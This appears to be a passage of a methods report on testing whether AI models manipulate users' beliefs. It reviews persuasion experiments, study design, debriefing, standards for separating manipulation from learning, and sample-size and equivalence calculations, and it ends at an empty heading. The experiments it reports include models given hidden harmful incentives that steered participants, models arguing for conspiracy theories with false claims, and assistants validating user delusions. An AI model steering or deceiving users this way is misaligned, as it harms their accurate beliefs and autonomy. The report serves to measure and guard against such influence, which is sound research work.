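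An odds ratio reflects the cards used for comparison as much as the model, as a hypothetical swap of the two sets of cards shows. Under non-explicit steering in health, 300 people strengthened their belief and 300 did not, so the odds were 1. The odds ratio is 0.73 against the health cards but would be 4.9 against the finance cards. The finance model's odds ratio would fall from 3.53 to 0.52 against the health cards. Nobody could run this swap in practice, since supplement reviews don't bear on investment funds.

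The researchers recognise the problem and suggest that participants may have found the health cards, presented as focus group reviews, more convincing than the finance cards, which gave analysts' views, or the policy cards, which summarised search results. The model also seems to have been worse in health. Under non-explicit steering, participants rated its knowledge at 2.8 out of 5 in health, compared with 4.1 in finance and 4.3 in policy, and found it more repetitive. A placebo group in each domain would have distinguished the effect of a weak model from that of convincing cards.

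In 22 of 24 comparisons, participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in how often they changed their answers or acted on them. But each comparison pooled people who had talked with the model and people who had read the cards, so these results don't show whether the model's effect differs by country. Testing that would require comparing treatment effects between countries.

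### PUPPET: hidden incentives in everyday advice

The Google DeepMind experiments set up an investment platform and a policy debate. *The Hidden Puppet Master*, whose framework is called PUPPET, used questions that people might ask a chatbot anyway, such as whether to start investing or what to do about loneliness. It recruited 1,035 participants in the US and the UK. Each participant picked a question, rated a related statement from 0 to 100, exchanged five to ten messages with GPT-4o, and rated the statement again.

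Four of the six groups talked with a model with a hidden incentive that was either harmful or prosocial. On loneliness, for instance, the harmful incentive was to encourage emotional reliance on the AI, and the prosocial one was to encourage support from other people. At each turn, the software offered this model three persuasive tactics drawn at random, and the model could use one or none. The other two groups talked with a model instructed to stay neutral and give balanced pros and cons. In three of the six groups, the model also had a profile of the participant, including their personality, values and life goals.

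The first version of the paper reports these average shifts, where a positive number means movement in the direction of the hidden incentive:

| Model's instructions | With the participant's profile | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful incentive | +10.4 | +9.7 |
| Prosocial incentive | −0.4 | −2.8 |
| Neutral | −0.5 | +3.5 |

Harmful incentives moved people about 10 points on average, and prosocial ones hardly moved them. The profile made no significant difference. Individual shifts varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 22 points, so many people exposed to harmful incentives moved in the opposite direction.

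The researchers attribute this to people already agreeing with much of what the prosocial model was promoting, which left little room for their ratings to change. The wording of the statements may also have contributed. Many expressed the harmful position, for example that overworking can improve life outcomes, and a prosocial model that presents several perspectives gives people no particular reason to lower their rating.

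The paper's own figures suggest a general drift towards the statements. The paper reports an average shift of 5.8 points for the four groups with a hidden incentive, compared with 1.4 for the neutral groups. But the mean of the four averages in the table is only 4.2. Reversing the signs of the two prosocial figures gives 5.8, so that number apparently measures movement towards the statement, regardless of the incentive's direction.

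On that reading, people moved 10 points towards the statement when the incentive was harmful and 1.6 points towards it when the incentive was prosocial. The formulas for a reversed reward then apply, with an instruction in place of the reward. They give a shift of 4.2 points in the instructed direction and a common shift of 5.8 points, or 4.4 after subtracting the neutral groups' 1.4. Only about half of the harmful model's effect relative to the neutral assistants would therefore depend on which incentive it had. This estimate is rough because the prosocial instructions were not exact opposites of the harmful ones. But with only the harmful groups, researchers would have attributed the whole shift to the harmful incentive.

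The neutral groups in this study come closer to an ordinary assistant than any other group in either study. With a profile, the model produced a shift that was statistically indistinguishable from zero and small enough to pass the study's equivalence test. Without one, it produced a shift of 3.5 points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 6.6). The two results don't clearly differ, so there is little reason to think the profile caused the difference. Every participant discussed the topic they were rated on, so the study can't show how much people's views would have shifted after a conversation about something else.

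### Testing a trained assistant on ordinary tasks

Both studies gave a model a goal and measured how well it pursued that goal. This tests capability, which suits the studies' purpose. King describes the Google DeepMind study as a simulation of misuse, and the company uses such tests to track whether its models could systematically change people's beliefs in harmful ways. King also cautions that behaviour in the lab doesn't necessarily predict behaviour in the real world.

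A persuasion prompt also tests whether the model obeys. In their fourth study, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues told four models to argue that a conspiracy theory was true. Claude Opus 4.6 complied in 97% of conversations and raised belief by 23.2 points. GPT-5.2 complied in 21% and usually argued against the theory instead, so belief fell by 14.0 points. A developer who ran this test on GPT-5.2 would learn that it usually refuses to promote conspiracy theories, but not whether its training had taught it to steer people who ask for advice. Conversely, an assistant with no incentive to influence anyone might still argue very effectively when told to, and so fail the test, even though the path-specific objective doesn't guarantee that a model will be unpersuasive when instructed to persuade.

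A model can change users' beliefs even without the word "persuade" in its prompt. When Costello and colleagues instructed their model to inform people rather than persuade them, it still reduced conspiracy beliefs substantially. They had told it to supply relevant facts and counterarguments, and these changed people's minds.

A validation study should therefore give the assistant the same system prompt it will have in use, without adding a goal or a request for neutrality. PUPPET's neutral assistants don't meet this condition because they had instructions not to push. Participants should have a task of their own, so they want good advice and have no reason to treat the conversation as a debate. For the food assistant, they might plan a week of meals and receive vouchers for the plan they choose. PUPPET's method of letting people pick a realistic question would also work if the hidden incentives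 were removed.

The study should use topics where changing the user's mind could have earned reward during training. If the reward came from ratings at the end of each conversation, good candidates are topics where a reassured user gives a higher rating, as Alice did after her assistant soothed her worries about fast food. If the reward depended on sales, the candidates are choices between products. A topic where influence earned nothing is useful for comparison. Suppose the ordinary assistant moves people 6 points on meal plans and 1 point on library opening hours, and the path-specific assistant moves them 1 point on both. That pattern fits the removal of an incentive. If the path-specific assistant's effect were smaller by the same proportion on both topics, the assistant might just have become less informative.

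A group that talks with a model instructed to persuade is still useful for checking whether the study can detect influence. If even that model doesn't change people's views, the questionnaire is too insensitive or the conversation too short, and a null result for the trained assistant is little evidence that it doesn't influence users. Google DeepMind has released the materials for its experiments, so a developer could reuse the questions and tasks with a placebo group in place of the cards. A single session will still miss influence that builds up over time, which is why Velez and colleagues ran their experiment for eight weeks.

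### Consent and concealment

Participants have to consent before they know everything about the study, because they would watch for arguments about the belief under test if the consent form named it. The evidence on how much a warning matters is mixed. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a general warning, shown to randomly chosen participants before a persuasive conversation, gave them some protection. But in a study of conspiracy theories, Costello and colleagues told one group beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds, and its arguments still worked. People who have been warned may resist political arguments more than evidence against a conspiracy theory.

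Researchers tell participants part of the truth. The consent form in PUPPET mentioned mildly persuasive language and said that the researchers would explain more at the end. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues warned that information in the study might not be accurate. Google DeepMind's researchers used more deception. They invented organisations, supplements and investment funds, presented two of the tasks as trials of a new platform, and stopped participants from leaving the browser window to check whether these were real. An internal ethics committee oversaw the work.

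A test of a trained assistant needs less deception, because the task and the vouchers can be real. In the consent form, researchers can truthfully tell participants that they will use one of several AI assistants, that its advice may be wrong or one-sided, and that they will learn some details later. Researchers need to hide only which belief or preference they are studying and which version of the assistant each participant has.

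The risk remains, since some participants will talk with a model whose training rewarded it for influencing them. This is a reason to use low-stakes choices, such as one between two equally healthy meal plans. Both large studies avoided serious harm by using low-stakes choices, so they may provide little evidence about people in a medical or financial crisis.

### Correcting false beliefs afterwards

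Google DeepMind debriefed participants with a video, written information and a compulsory quiz. PUPPET's debriefing revealed the hidden incentive. Neither study reports asking participants for their belief again afterwards, so neither can show that the debriefing worked.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues measured participants' beliefs again after correcting what the AI had told them. Participants whose model had argued for a conspiracy theory first read that the AI might have used false information, and confirmed that they understood. They then talked with a second model, which had the full transcript and the first model's instructions, and which rebutted each false claim. In the first study, belief in the conspiracy theory had risen by 13.6 points, and the correction lowered it by 19.2, to 5.8 points below where it began. In the second study, belief ended 3.2 points below its starting level.

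The researchers conclude that the correction more than undid the effect, which is true when measured against participants' starting point. But some of the influence may have remained. People whose model had argued against the theory from the outset ended 12.1 points below their starting point in the first study and 12.9 in the second, and those who were misled and then corrected ended up believing the theory more than this group did. The two groups had different conversations, so the gap isn't a pure measure of leftover influence.

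Correcting false claims also doesn't address influence that doesn't depend on them. In the third study, a model required to use only accurate information still raised belief in conspiracy theories by about 4.6 points, mainly by selecting suggestive facts and omitting context. An assistant that has picked up a slant in training may well influence users in the same way, and a debriefing that lists its errors could then contain almost nothing.

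A validation study can instead give everyone, including the placebo group, the same balanced facts about the topic and then ask the main question a third time. The remaining effect is

remaining effect = average after debriefing, assistant group − average after debriefing, placebo group

Suppose both groups start at 55. The assistant group rises to 60 and falls to 56 after reading the facts, while the placebo group stays at 55 and then rises to 56. The remaining effect is zero, even though the assistant group is a point above its starting level, because the facts justify that point. If a gap remains, the researchers should give participants a further correction. They should check trust in AI the same way. In the first study by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, trust rose by half a point on a seven-point scale among people the model had misled. A rebuttal of claims about chemtrails may not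 bring it back down.

People who leave in the middle of a conversation miss the debriefing, so the researchers should send it to them through the panel. Debriefing is harder to time when a study measures how long a shift lasts. Correcting people at the end of the first session destroys the effect under study, but waiting may leave them with a false belief for weeks. The wait does little harm if the conversation was about two equally good meal plans, but it would be difficult to justify if it was about medical advice.

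## Telling manipulation from ordinary learning

Someone who thinks a daily milkshake is healthy should change their mind after talking with a good food assistant. A study that counted every change of mind as a failure would favour an assistant that withholds information.

Researchers therefore have to decide which shifts are acceptable, with no agreed method for doing so. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that current frameworks do not reliably separate helpful support, legitimate persuasion and manipulation. Researchers could check whether the belief moved towards the truth, whether the assistant bypassed the person's reasoning, whether the person endorses the change after learning how it came about, or whether people reach the same view after balanced deliberation. The same shift can meet some of these standards and fail others.

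### Whether the belief moved towards the truth

Truth is the most natural standard for beliefs that someone can check. Researchers can score each answer by its squared distance from the truth, as the quadratic payment rule does. Suppose two people start with 55% confidence in a false claim, then shift by about the same amount in opposite directions. The one who drops to 43% cuts their squared error from 0.30 to 0.18, while the one who rises to 69% increases it to 0.48.

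Costello, Pelrine and colleagues deliberately produced shifts of about these sizes in four experiments on conspiracy theories, which included 3,996 Americans. They kept only people who rated their chosen theory between 25 and 75 out of 100, and randomly assigned each person to a model that argued for or against the theory. Using unsure people made the comparison fair, because convinced believers and firm sceptics differ in many other ways.

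The first three experiments used versions of GPT-4o:

| Model | Shift when it argued for the theory | Shift when it argued against | False claims, arguing for | False claims, arguing against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| Standard, told to argue only with accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% | 4.0% |

In the first two experiments, the two effects did not differ significantly in size. Yet an automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false, so one model was mostly misleading people and the other was mostly correcting them. Measuring only the size of the shift would have made the two models look about equally harmful.

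Looking only for very large shifts would have been worse. In the first experiment, 16% of the people whose model argued against the theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those whose model argued for it. A 40-point threshold would have flagged the model that was usually right more than twice as often as the other. The researchers made this comparison after seeing the data, but they found the same pattern in the fourth experiment.

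The size of a belief change is also a poor guide to its effect on behavior. In the fourth experiment, participants talked with one of four newer models. Before and after the conversation, they wrote a mock social media post and rated how likely they would be to share it. When the models argued against a theory, the proportion of people who would share a post supporting it fell by 23.9 percentage points. When the models argued for a theory, that proportion rose by at most 8.8 points, and the rise was not statistically significant for any model. Yet three of the four models had substantially changed private beliefs in both directions.

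The truth standard has to apply to the user's conclusion, because checking an assistant's claims one at a time can miss a misleading selection of facts. Models arguing for a theory still raised belief in it by 10.7, 11.5 and 5.1 points in the most accurate quarter of conversations in the first three experiments, respectively.

An assistant can also use a bad method to lead someone to a true conclusion. The model without safeguards made false claims when it argued against conspiracy theories too, and a lie that talks someone out of a false theory would pass this standard. An assistant can also move someone too far. If the evidence supports 70% confidence in a claim and the assistant moves someone from 50% to 95%, they end up further from what the evidence supports than where they started. Researchers can't apply this standard to most preferences or political views.

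### Whether the assistant bypassed reasoning

Judging the means of influence avoids that last problem, because someone can reason well or badly about a preference. It also counts a helpful lie as manipulation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* defines manipulation as persuasion that deliberately subverts honesty, transparency and autonomy, and contrasts it with appeals to reasoning and evidence. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* draws a similar contrast between reasons a person can consciously evaluate and influence that works covertly.

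Manipulation is hard to tell from ordinary learning in a real conversation. A doctor who frightens a smoker with accurate survival figures is appealing to both emotion and evidence. *The Hidden Puppet Master* uses hidden influence, exploited weaknesses and tailoring to the individual as criteria for manipulation but does not require all of them, so two raters could agree on which features are present and still disagree on whether the conversation is manipulative. Raters can agree more easily on counts of manipulative cues, but these counts have poorly predicted how far people's beliefs move.

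These definitions also make a path-specific objective hard to test, because they depend on the influencer's purpose. Google DeepMind's definition requires the subversion to be deliberate, and *The Hidden Puppet Master* describes manipulation as covert optimization for an undisclosed objective. If path-specific training works, the assistant has no such purpose, so a slant it absorbed from its pretraining text would not count as manipulation, however much it influenced people. A developer who judged only the means of influence could clear the assistant almost by definition, without testing whether unintended influence does harm.

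Researchers can test part of this standard by extracting the factual claims from the assistant's conversations and showing them to a separate group as a plain list. If the list moves people by 2 points and the conversation moves them by 5, the facts alone do not account for the other 3. Those 3 points could come from flattery or pressure, or from the chance to ask questions, so the researchers would still need to read the conversations.

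### Whether people endorse the change once they know its cause

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes rational persuasion as honest argument that leads people to authentically endorse their new beliefs. To apply this standard, researchers can tell participants which answers the assistant's training rewarded and what it left out, and then ask the main question again. This works for preferences as well as beliefs, and participants judge for themselves whether they endorse the change.

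The researchers have to explain the influence first, because people may not notice it themselves. In the first conspiracy experiment, participants rated the model that argued for the theory as no more biased than the one that argued against it, and they thought its arguments were stronger. The second result may not hold generally. When Costello and colleagues pooled all four experiments and kept only conversations in which the model had followed its instructions, participants rated the models that argued against the theories slightly better.

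In the fourth experiment, both groups had a corrective conversation afterwards, which reversed the effect of arguing for a theory but preserved the effect of arguing against it. An endorsement test should distinguish misleading people from informing them in this way. However, the correction included new arguments as well as disclosure, so the result does not show what disclosure alone would have done.

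The main objection is that people judge the change after it has already affected how they think. Alice, whose assistant soothed her worries about fast food, ended up really satisfied and might well endorse what it did. People can also reject a sound belief because they resent having been steered towards it. The readers in the e-book experiment became less likely to keep their books after learning about the sponsorship, although the books were the same.

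### Whether balanced deliberation leads to the same view

A *deliberative poll* surveys a random sample of citizens, gives them balanced briefing materials, has them discuss the issue in small groups and question experts, and surveys them again. According to *Considered Opinions*, it is meant to show what the public would think if it thought more earnestly and had more information. In *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt propose that an AI's influence on a user should resemble the influence such a poll would have had on them. People then need to agree only on a fair process, not on which way opinions should move. The poll's role here is much like that of the default policy in a path-specific objective.

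The same researchers built *DeliberationBench* to make this comparison. They took 65 proposals from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023 with 2,460 participants in total. Of these, 29 concerned US policy, such as a wealth tax or ranked-choice voting, and 36 concerned how chatbots should behave. They then recruited 4,088 Americans and randomly assigned each to one of 12 topics and one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. The treatment group discussed their topic with the model for about ten minutes on average, while the placebo group talked about travel. Everyone rated the proposals from 0 to 10 before and after the conversation.

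For each proposal, the researchers calculated how far average opinion moved after the AI conversations and how far it had moved in the original poll. Proposals that gained support in the polls also tended to gain support in the conversations, both for US policy (*p* = 0.02) and for chatbots (*p* = 0.01). Among people who discussed travel, there was no clear association for either set (*p* = 0.46 and 0.26), so discussing the topic seems to have produced the association.

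A correlation of this kind ignores two things that matter in a validation study. Here are three invented assistants:

| Proposal | Shift in the poll | Timid assistant | Forceful assistant | Assistant that promotes everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth tax | +1 | +0.2 | +3 | +2 |
| Ranked-choice voting | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Voter identification | −1 | −0.2 | −3 | 0 |

All three have a correlation of 1 with the poll, but the forceful assistant moves people three times as far as deliberation did, and the last one adds a point of support to every proposal, whatever its merits. A developer should therefore compare the size and average of the shifts as well as their pattern.

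The researchers found no significant overall difference in how the six models changed people's views. They tested each of the 12 topics separately, and only US emissions targets gave a low *p*-value (0.01), which was not significant after correcting for the number of tests. They call the models strikingly similar, but the comparison was not very sensitive because each model discussed each topic with only about 43 people. If individual shifts have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between two models on one proposal has a margin of error of about ±0.6 points. Pooling several proposals reduces this somewhat, but a developer could not rely on a study of this size to distinguish an assistant with anti-manipulation training from one without it.

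Unlike deliberation, the conversations did not bring people's opinions closer together. The standard deviation of opinions rose by about 0.1 points after people talked with an AI, whereas it had fallen by 0.13 in the polls. The gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed by 0.31 points in the polls but did not clearly change in the AI study. The researchers suggest that the models' responses may have matched what people wanted to hear, but have not tested this.

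Part of the contrast in spread may have another cause. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) analysed participants from all four countries in the 2023 Meta forum, the source of the chatbot proposals. The variance of opinions on a typical question fell by 9.3% among people who deliberated, but it also fell by 5.8% in a control group that only answered the survey twice. In the AI study, the rise in spread did not differ significantly from the change in the travel group (*p* = 0.07).

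### Whether deliberative polls deserve to be the standard

The argument for deliberation assumes that deliberation changes opinions mainly through the exchange of reasons, a premise that *Change for the Better* calls "buried". If people instead conform to their group or defer to its more powerful members, a conversation's resemblance to deliberation does not count in its favor.

Some evidence supports the premise. *When Deliberation Produces Persuasion rather than Polarization* studied town hall meetings held on one day in 2010 in 19 American cities, where the organizers assigned participants to tables at random. Random seating makes it easier to separate the effect of the discussion from the effect of people choosing whom to sit with. The pattern of persuasion did not fit the common finding that small groups push their members towards extremes.

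Goyal and colleagues provide more ambiguous evidence. They matched discussion transcripts with opinion changes in 116 small groups at American colleges. On a scale from 0 (opposed) to 2 (in favour), a discussion that was one point more favourable to a proposal went with a rise of 1.6 points out of 10 in the group's support for it. The link was stronger when speakers justified their statements better, which fits the theory, but it was also present at average levels of justification, as one would expect if people were going along with the group. The study measured justification by whether a statement included examples or anecdotes, and a vivid anecdote can be a poor reason. The study is also observational, so people may have spoken in favour because the briefing materials had already persuaded them.

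Deliberation may also favour some political positions over others. In *Is Deliberation Neutral?*, Gastil, Bacci and Dollinger (2010) examined 65 statements on which participants in earlier deliberative polls had significantly changed their views. The changes had no overall left-right tendency (a correlation of 0.02), but they leaned weakly towards cosmopolitan positions (0.21) and perhaps towards egalitarian ones (0.17). The sample was small and left out every statement on which opinion had not clearly moved. If the leaning is real, either the facts or the format of the polls could favour those positions. In both cases, an assistant that changed users' views in the same way as the polls would have the same leaning.

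It is also unclear how long the changes last and which part of the event causes them. Lupia argues in *The problems of deliberative polls effects* that researchers who claim lasting effects need to compare participants with a control group weeks and months later. He also wants them to test the briefing materials, presentations and conversations separately.

For an assistant, the practical limits are at least as serious. *DeliberationBench* left out topics such as immigration because the relevant facts had changed since the last poll, and all its data come from the United States. Assistants also discuss everyday subjects, such as meal plans, on which nobody has held a deliberative poll. Simulated deliberation may be a poor substitute. *Can LLMs deliberate?* found that groups of language models voiced far fewer perspectives than human groups (6.5 against 18.8), and that the models' opinions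 spread out during the discussion while those of human groups came together.

Deliberative polls are therefore more useful as a warning sign than as a target. Kroner Dale and colleagues similarly treat a zero correlation, and especially a negative one, as a cause for concern. They do not claim that a perfect correlation would be best, because an assistant might have better information than the poll's participants. They also note that a model could move people's views in the right direction with faulty arguments, and they recommend using the benchmark alongside other tests.

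### What transcripts can and cannot show

All four standards require a study with participants, which is slow and expensive, but a company already has millions of real conversations. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations from one week on Anthropic's Claude.ai in December 2025. They call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements do not reflect their own values, or their actions do not fit those values. This definition combines the truth standard with something close to endorsement.

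A person's real values are seldom clear from a transcript, so the researchers mainly counted conversations with the *potential* to disempower the user. A language model rated each relevant conversation from "none" to "severe" for each kind of distortion. For example, an assistant that confirms a user's delusion about a government plot creates severe potential for distorted beliefs. Severe potential was most common for distorted beliefs, at 0.076% of conversations (about one in 1,300). About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software.

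These rates are approximate. The model's ratings were within one level of a human rater's more than 95% of the time, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale. Rating every conversation "mild" would pass it for all conversations except those the human rated "severe".

Even perfect ratings would not show that anyone's belief had changed. Suppose one user arrives 90% sure that colleagues are spying on them and leaves 90% sure, while another goes from 50% to 90%. If both ask for confirmation and get it, their transcripts may look the same. This is a realistic example, because the most common pattern in the flagged conversations was a user seeking validation and the assistant providing it. A transcript also doesn't show what the user would have believed without the assistant.

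The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as users acting on a false belief or regretting a message the assistant had written for them. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%. They think these figures are probably lower bounds, since a user who regrets something later may never come back to say so.

Users' approval does not fill this gap. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with at least moderate potential to disempower users got more thumbs-up than average, as did those in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. Conversations with signs of regret about an action got fewer. Sharma and colleagues also report that most users who had adopted false beliefs kept believing them, so the endorsement test has to include disclosure.

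Transcripts are still a good way to choose which topics to study. A developer planning a randomized study would learn more from conversations about relationships than from ones about software.

### Choosing the standard before seeing the data

A developer who already has the results can often find a standard that the assistant passes. If a harmful assistant had a 20% chance of passing each of four standards by luck, and the chances were independent, it would pass at least one 59% of the time. Before recruitment begins, the study plan should therefore name the standard for each outcome and set a pass mark. *DeliberationBench* registered its main comparison in advance, but it has no pass mark that a developer could adopt.

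Reversing the reward leaves less for the standard to decide. The facts about two meal plans are the same whichever plan the training rewarded. If the two versions of an assistant move similar groups in opposite directions on a question of fact, at most one of them can be moving the average towards the truth. A shift in the rewarded direction is therefore suspect even before anyone has settled what the truth is. The common shift is harder to judge, because it could be good advice or a shared slant. For the food assistant, the plan might judge it like this:

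| Outcome | Standard | Where the reference comes from | What counts against the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief about how much plan A lowers cholesterol | Truth | Dietitians who do not know which plan the training rewarded | The average moves away from their estimate |
| Support for a tax on sugary drinks | Balanced deliberation | A recent deliberative poll, or a group that discusses a balanced text | Opinion moves the other way, or much further |
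| Preference between plans A and B | Endorsement | The participants, after disclosure | Most of the shift disappears |

The plan should replace "much further" and "most" with numbers. People who rate transcripts for deception or pressure should not know which training the assistant had. The plan should also include a rule for mixed verdicts, such as when an assistant moves people towards the truth by telling them something false. That could reasonably count as a failure, because an assistant that does this will mislead people whenever it is wrong.

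## How many participants are needed, and how to show that a shift is absent

A developer who tests a path-specific objective hopes to find that the assistant leaves users' beliefs and preferences roughly where they would have been without it. An ordinary significance test can't establish this, because it only checks whether an effect is distinguishable from zero, and almost any effect can go undetected if the study is small enough.

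Suppose an assistant moves people 2 points towards meal plan A on a 100-point scale, and researchers compare 100 people who used it with 100 who had a placebo conversation. With a realistic amount of noise, they would get a significant result only about 16% of the time. Otherwise they would report "no significant difference", and a careless reader would conclude that the assistant has no influence.

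In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues changed one feature of their debunking AI at a time and found that most changes did not detectably weaken it. But they calculated that a difference had to be about 6 or 7 points, more than half of the AI's whole effect, for a comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting it. When they warned participants that the AI would try to change their minds, belief fell by an estimated 1.8 points less than without the warning. The 95% credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) ran from 6.1 points less to 2.5 points more, so the warning may have had no effect or may have removed half of the AI's effect.

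They also reported *Bayes factors*, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. The data were 6.5 times as probable if the warning made no difference as they were under the alternative hypothesis that it did. That is some evidence for no difference, but the ratio depends on the effect sizes the alternative predicts. If it mostly predicts large effects, a small real effect will fit the hypothesis of no difference better than it fits the alternative.

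### Testing whether a shift is small enough

No study of a sample can show that an effect is exactly zero. An *equivalence test* checks whether the effect is smaller than a margin the researchers fixed in advance. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, explains the usual procedure, which uses two one-sided tests. With a margin of 2 points, one test has to reject a true effect of +2 or more, and the other has to reject a true effect of −2 or less. If each test uses the 5% level, this amounts to checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −2 and +2.

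An effect can be significant, equivalent to zero, both or neither. These invented results assume a standard deviation of 15 points after adjusting for first answers:

| People per group | Estimated shift | 90% interval | Significantly different from zero? | Equivalent to zero within 2 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.3 | −3.2 to 3.8 | No | No |
| 964 | 0.3 | −0.8 to 1.4 | No | Yes |
| 964 | 1.6 | 0.5 to 2.7 | Yes | No |
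| 5,000 | 0.8 | 0.3 to 1.3 | Yes | Yes |

The first two studies have the same estimate, but only the second is evidence that the assistant has little influence.

A small trial with breast cancer patients in Croatia had results like the first two rows. *No overall differences in breast cancer patients' perception and comprehension* (2026) compared ChatGPT's summaries of medical evidence with the original summaries. Among 133 patients, no outcome differed significantly overall. Equivalence tests supported equivalence for patients' intention to follow the advice, their comprehension, their trust and the clarity of the text, but not for their confidence in their decisions. The researchers ran these tests after the fact, which is weaker than fixing the margin beforehand, because someone who has seen the interval can choose a margin that contains it.

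### Choosing the margin

Whether a study passes depends on the margin as well as the data. The study in the second row passes with a margin of 2 points but would fail with a margin of 1.

Researchers with no better basis for choosing a margin sometimes use a convention. *Changes in social norms during the early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, a survey across 43 countries, used a tenth of a standard deviation, which is 2.5 points if answers have a standard deviation of 25. Others derive the margin from earlier results. *Validating genuine changes in heartbeat-evoked potentials using pseudotrials and surrogate procedures* used the lowest confidence limit in a meta-analysis, 0.19 standard deviations, which is nearly 5 points on the same assumption. *Effects of tDCS on the attentional blink revisited*, which repeated a brain-stimulation experiment, used the effect that the original study had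 a 33% chance of detecting. This is a fair way to challenge an earlier finding but would be a poor safety standard, because a smaller original study produces a wider margin. An original study with 100 people per group would give a margin of about 3.2 points, and one with 25 per group would give 6.4.

In medicine, the margin can be the smallest change that patients notice. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives the example of back pain, where patients start to feel "slightly better" after a change of 9 millimetres on a 100-millimetre scale. This way of setting the margin doesn't work for manipulation, because a large part of the worry is influence that people don't notice.

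When choosing an equivalence margin, a developer should start from how much harm a shift could do across all the assistant's users. *That's just like, your opinion, man*, a study of whether repetition makes opinions seem truer, describes effects that are both statistically significant and equivalent to zero as too small to care about. That is reasonable for a laboratory effect, but an eight-week field experiment by Velez and colleagues shows why it may not be for an assistant. Their covert chatbot moved people's views on universal basic income by 0.034 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.018. On a scale with a standard deviation of 25 points, the estimate is 0.85 points and the 90% interval runs from about 0.1 to 1.6. A chatbot deliberately trying to persuade its users would therefore pass an equivalence test with a 2-point margin. Velez and colleagues consider the effect small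 but note that effects of this size could matter in a close election.

A stricter margin requires many more participants. In the same experiment, one openly persuasive conversation shifted attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations and hypothetical votes by 21 percentage points. If votes shift in proportion to attitudes, keeping the change in votes below 1 percentage point requires a margin of about 0.4 points on the 100-point attitude scale, and a study would need about 21,000 people per group to show that the shift is within that margin. A margin of 2 points is easier to defend for a choice between two equally healthy meal plans.

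If asking people the same question twice shrinks measured effects by a fifth, a developer who wants to rule out a true shift of 2 points should test whether the measured shift is smaller than 1.6 points.

### The sample-size formula

For two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each is

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × *s*²(1 − *r*²) / *d*²

Here *s* is the standard deviation of answers, *r* is the correlation between first and second answers, and *d* is the smallest difference the study should detect. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 to 80% *power*, meaning an 80% chance of a significant result if the true difference is *d*. If *s* is 25 and *r* is 0.8, adjusting for first answers reduces the standard deviation to 15, and detecting a 2-point difference takes about 883 people per group.

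For an equivalence test, *d* becomes the margin, and 1.645 + 1.28 replaces 1.96 + 0.84. The 1.645 belongs to a one-sided test at the 5% level. The 1.28 is larger than 0.84 because the study must pass both one-sided tests, so each can have only half of the 20% chance of failure. Showing that a shift lies within 2 points then takes about 964 people per group:

| Correlation between answers | Remaining standard deviation | People per group to detect 2 points | People per group to show equivalence within 2 points |
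|---|---|---|---|
| No first answer | 25 | 2,453 | 2,676 |
| 0.6 | 20 | 1,570 | 1,713 |
| 0.8 | 15 | 883 | 964 |
| 0.9 | 10.9 | 466 | 509 |

The last column assumes that the true shift is zero, which is optimistic for an assistant that gives useful advice. At a correlation of 0.8, the requirement rises from 964 to about 1,260 if the true shift is half a point, and to about 2,780 if it is 1 point. A developer who plans for a shift of zero will probably fail to show equivalence if the assistant has a harmless 1-point effect.

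Adjusting for several earlier answers can increase precision more than adjusting for one. Velez and colleagues adjusted for six pre-treatment measurements of each person's views. Their standard error implies that this left about 45% of the original standard deviation, compared with 60% after adjusting for a single first answer that has a correlation of 0.8 with the later one. At that precision, a study could detect a 2-point difference with about 500 people per group instead of 883. Simplifying the outcome reduces precision. The covert chatbot's influence was significant on their three-question index, but when they reduced one of the questions to support or no support, the estimate was 1 percentage point with a standard error of 1.36.

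### Comparing two objectives

In the four-group design, with two training objectives and two reward directions, the shift in the rewarded direction is half the difference between the A version and the B version, so its standard error is half that difference's standard error. With 500 people in each group, the standard error is 0.47 points for each objective's shift and 0.67 points for the difference between the two objectives' shifts. The smallest difference between objectives that the study can detect with 80% power is therefore about 1.9 points, which is 0.67 multiplied by 2.8 (the sum of 1.96 and 0.84).

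If ordinary training produces a shift of 6 points in the rewarded direction and path-specific training produces 0.5, as in the invented results for the meal plans, 2,000 people are more than enough to detect the difference. If ordinary training produces a shift of only 2 points, 2,000 people are barely enough to detect that path-specific training removed all of it. Detecting that it removed half would take about 1,770 people per group, or 7,000 in total.

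The two path-specific groups are also enough for an equivalence test. If the true shift in the rewarded direction is zero, 500 people in each group give an 80% chance of showing that the shift is within 1.4 points of zero. The common shift is harder to measure because it depends on the placebo group. With 500 people in that group too, the smallest detectable common shift is 2.3 points. Doubling the placebo group to 1,000 lowers this to 1.9 points, so the placebo group should be larger than the others if the common shift matters.

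### What recent trials suggest about effect sizes

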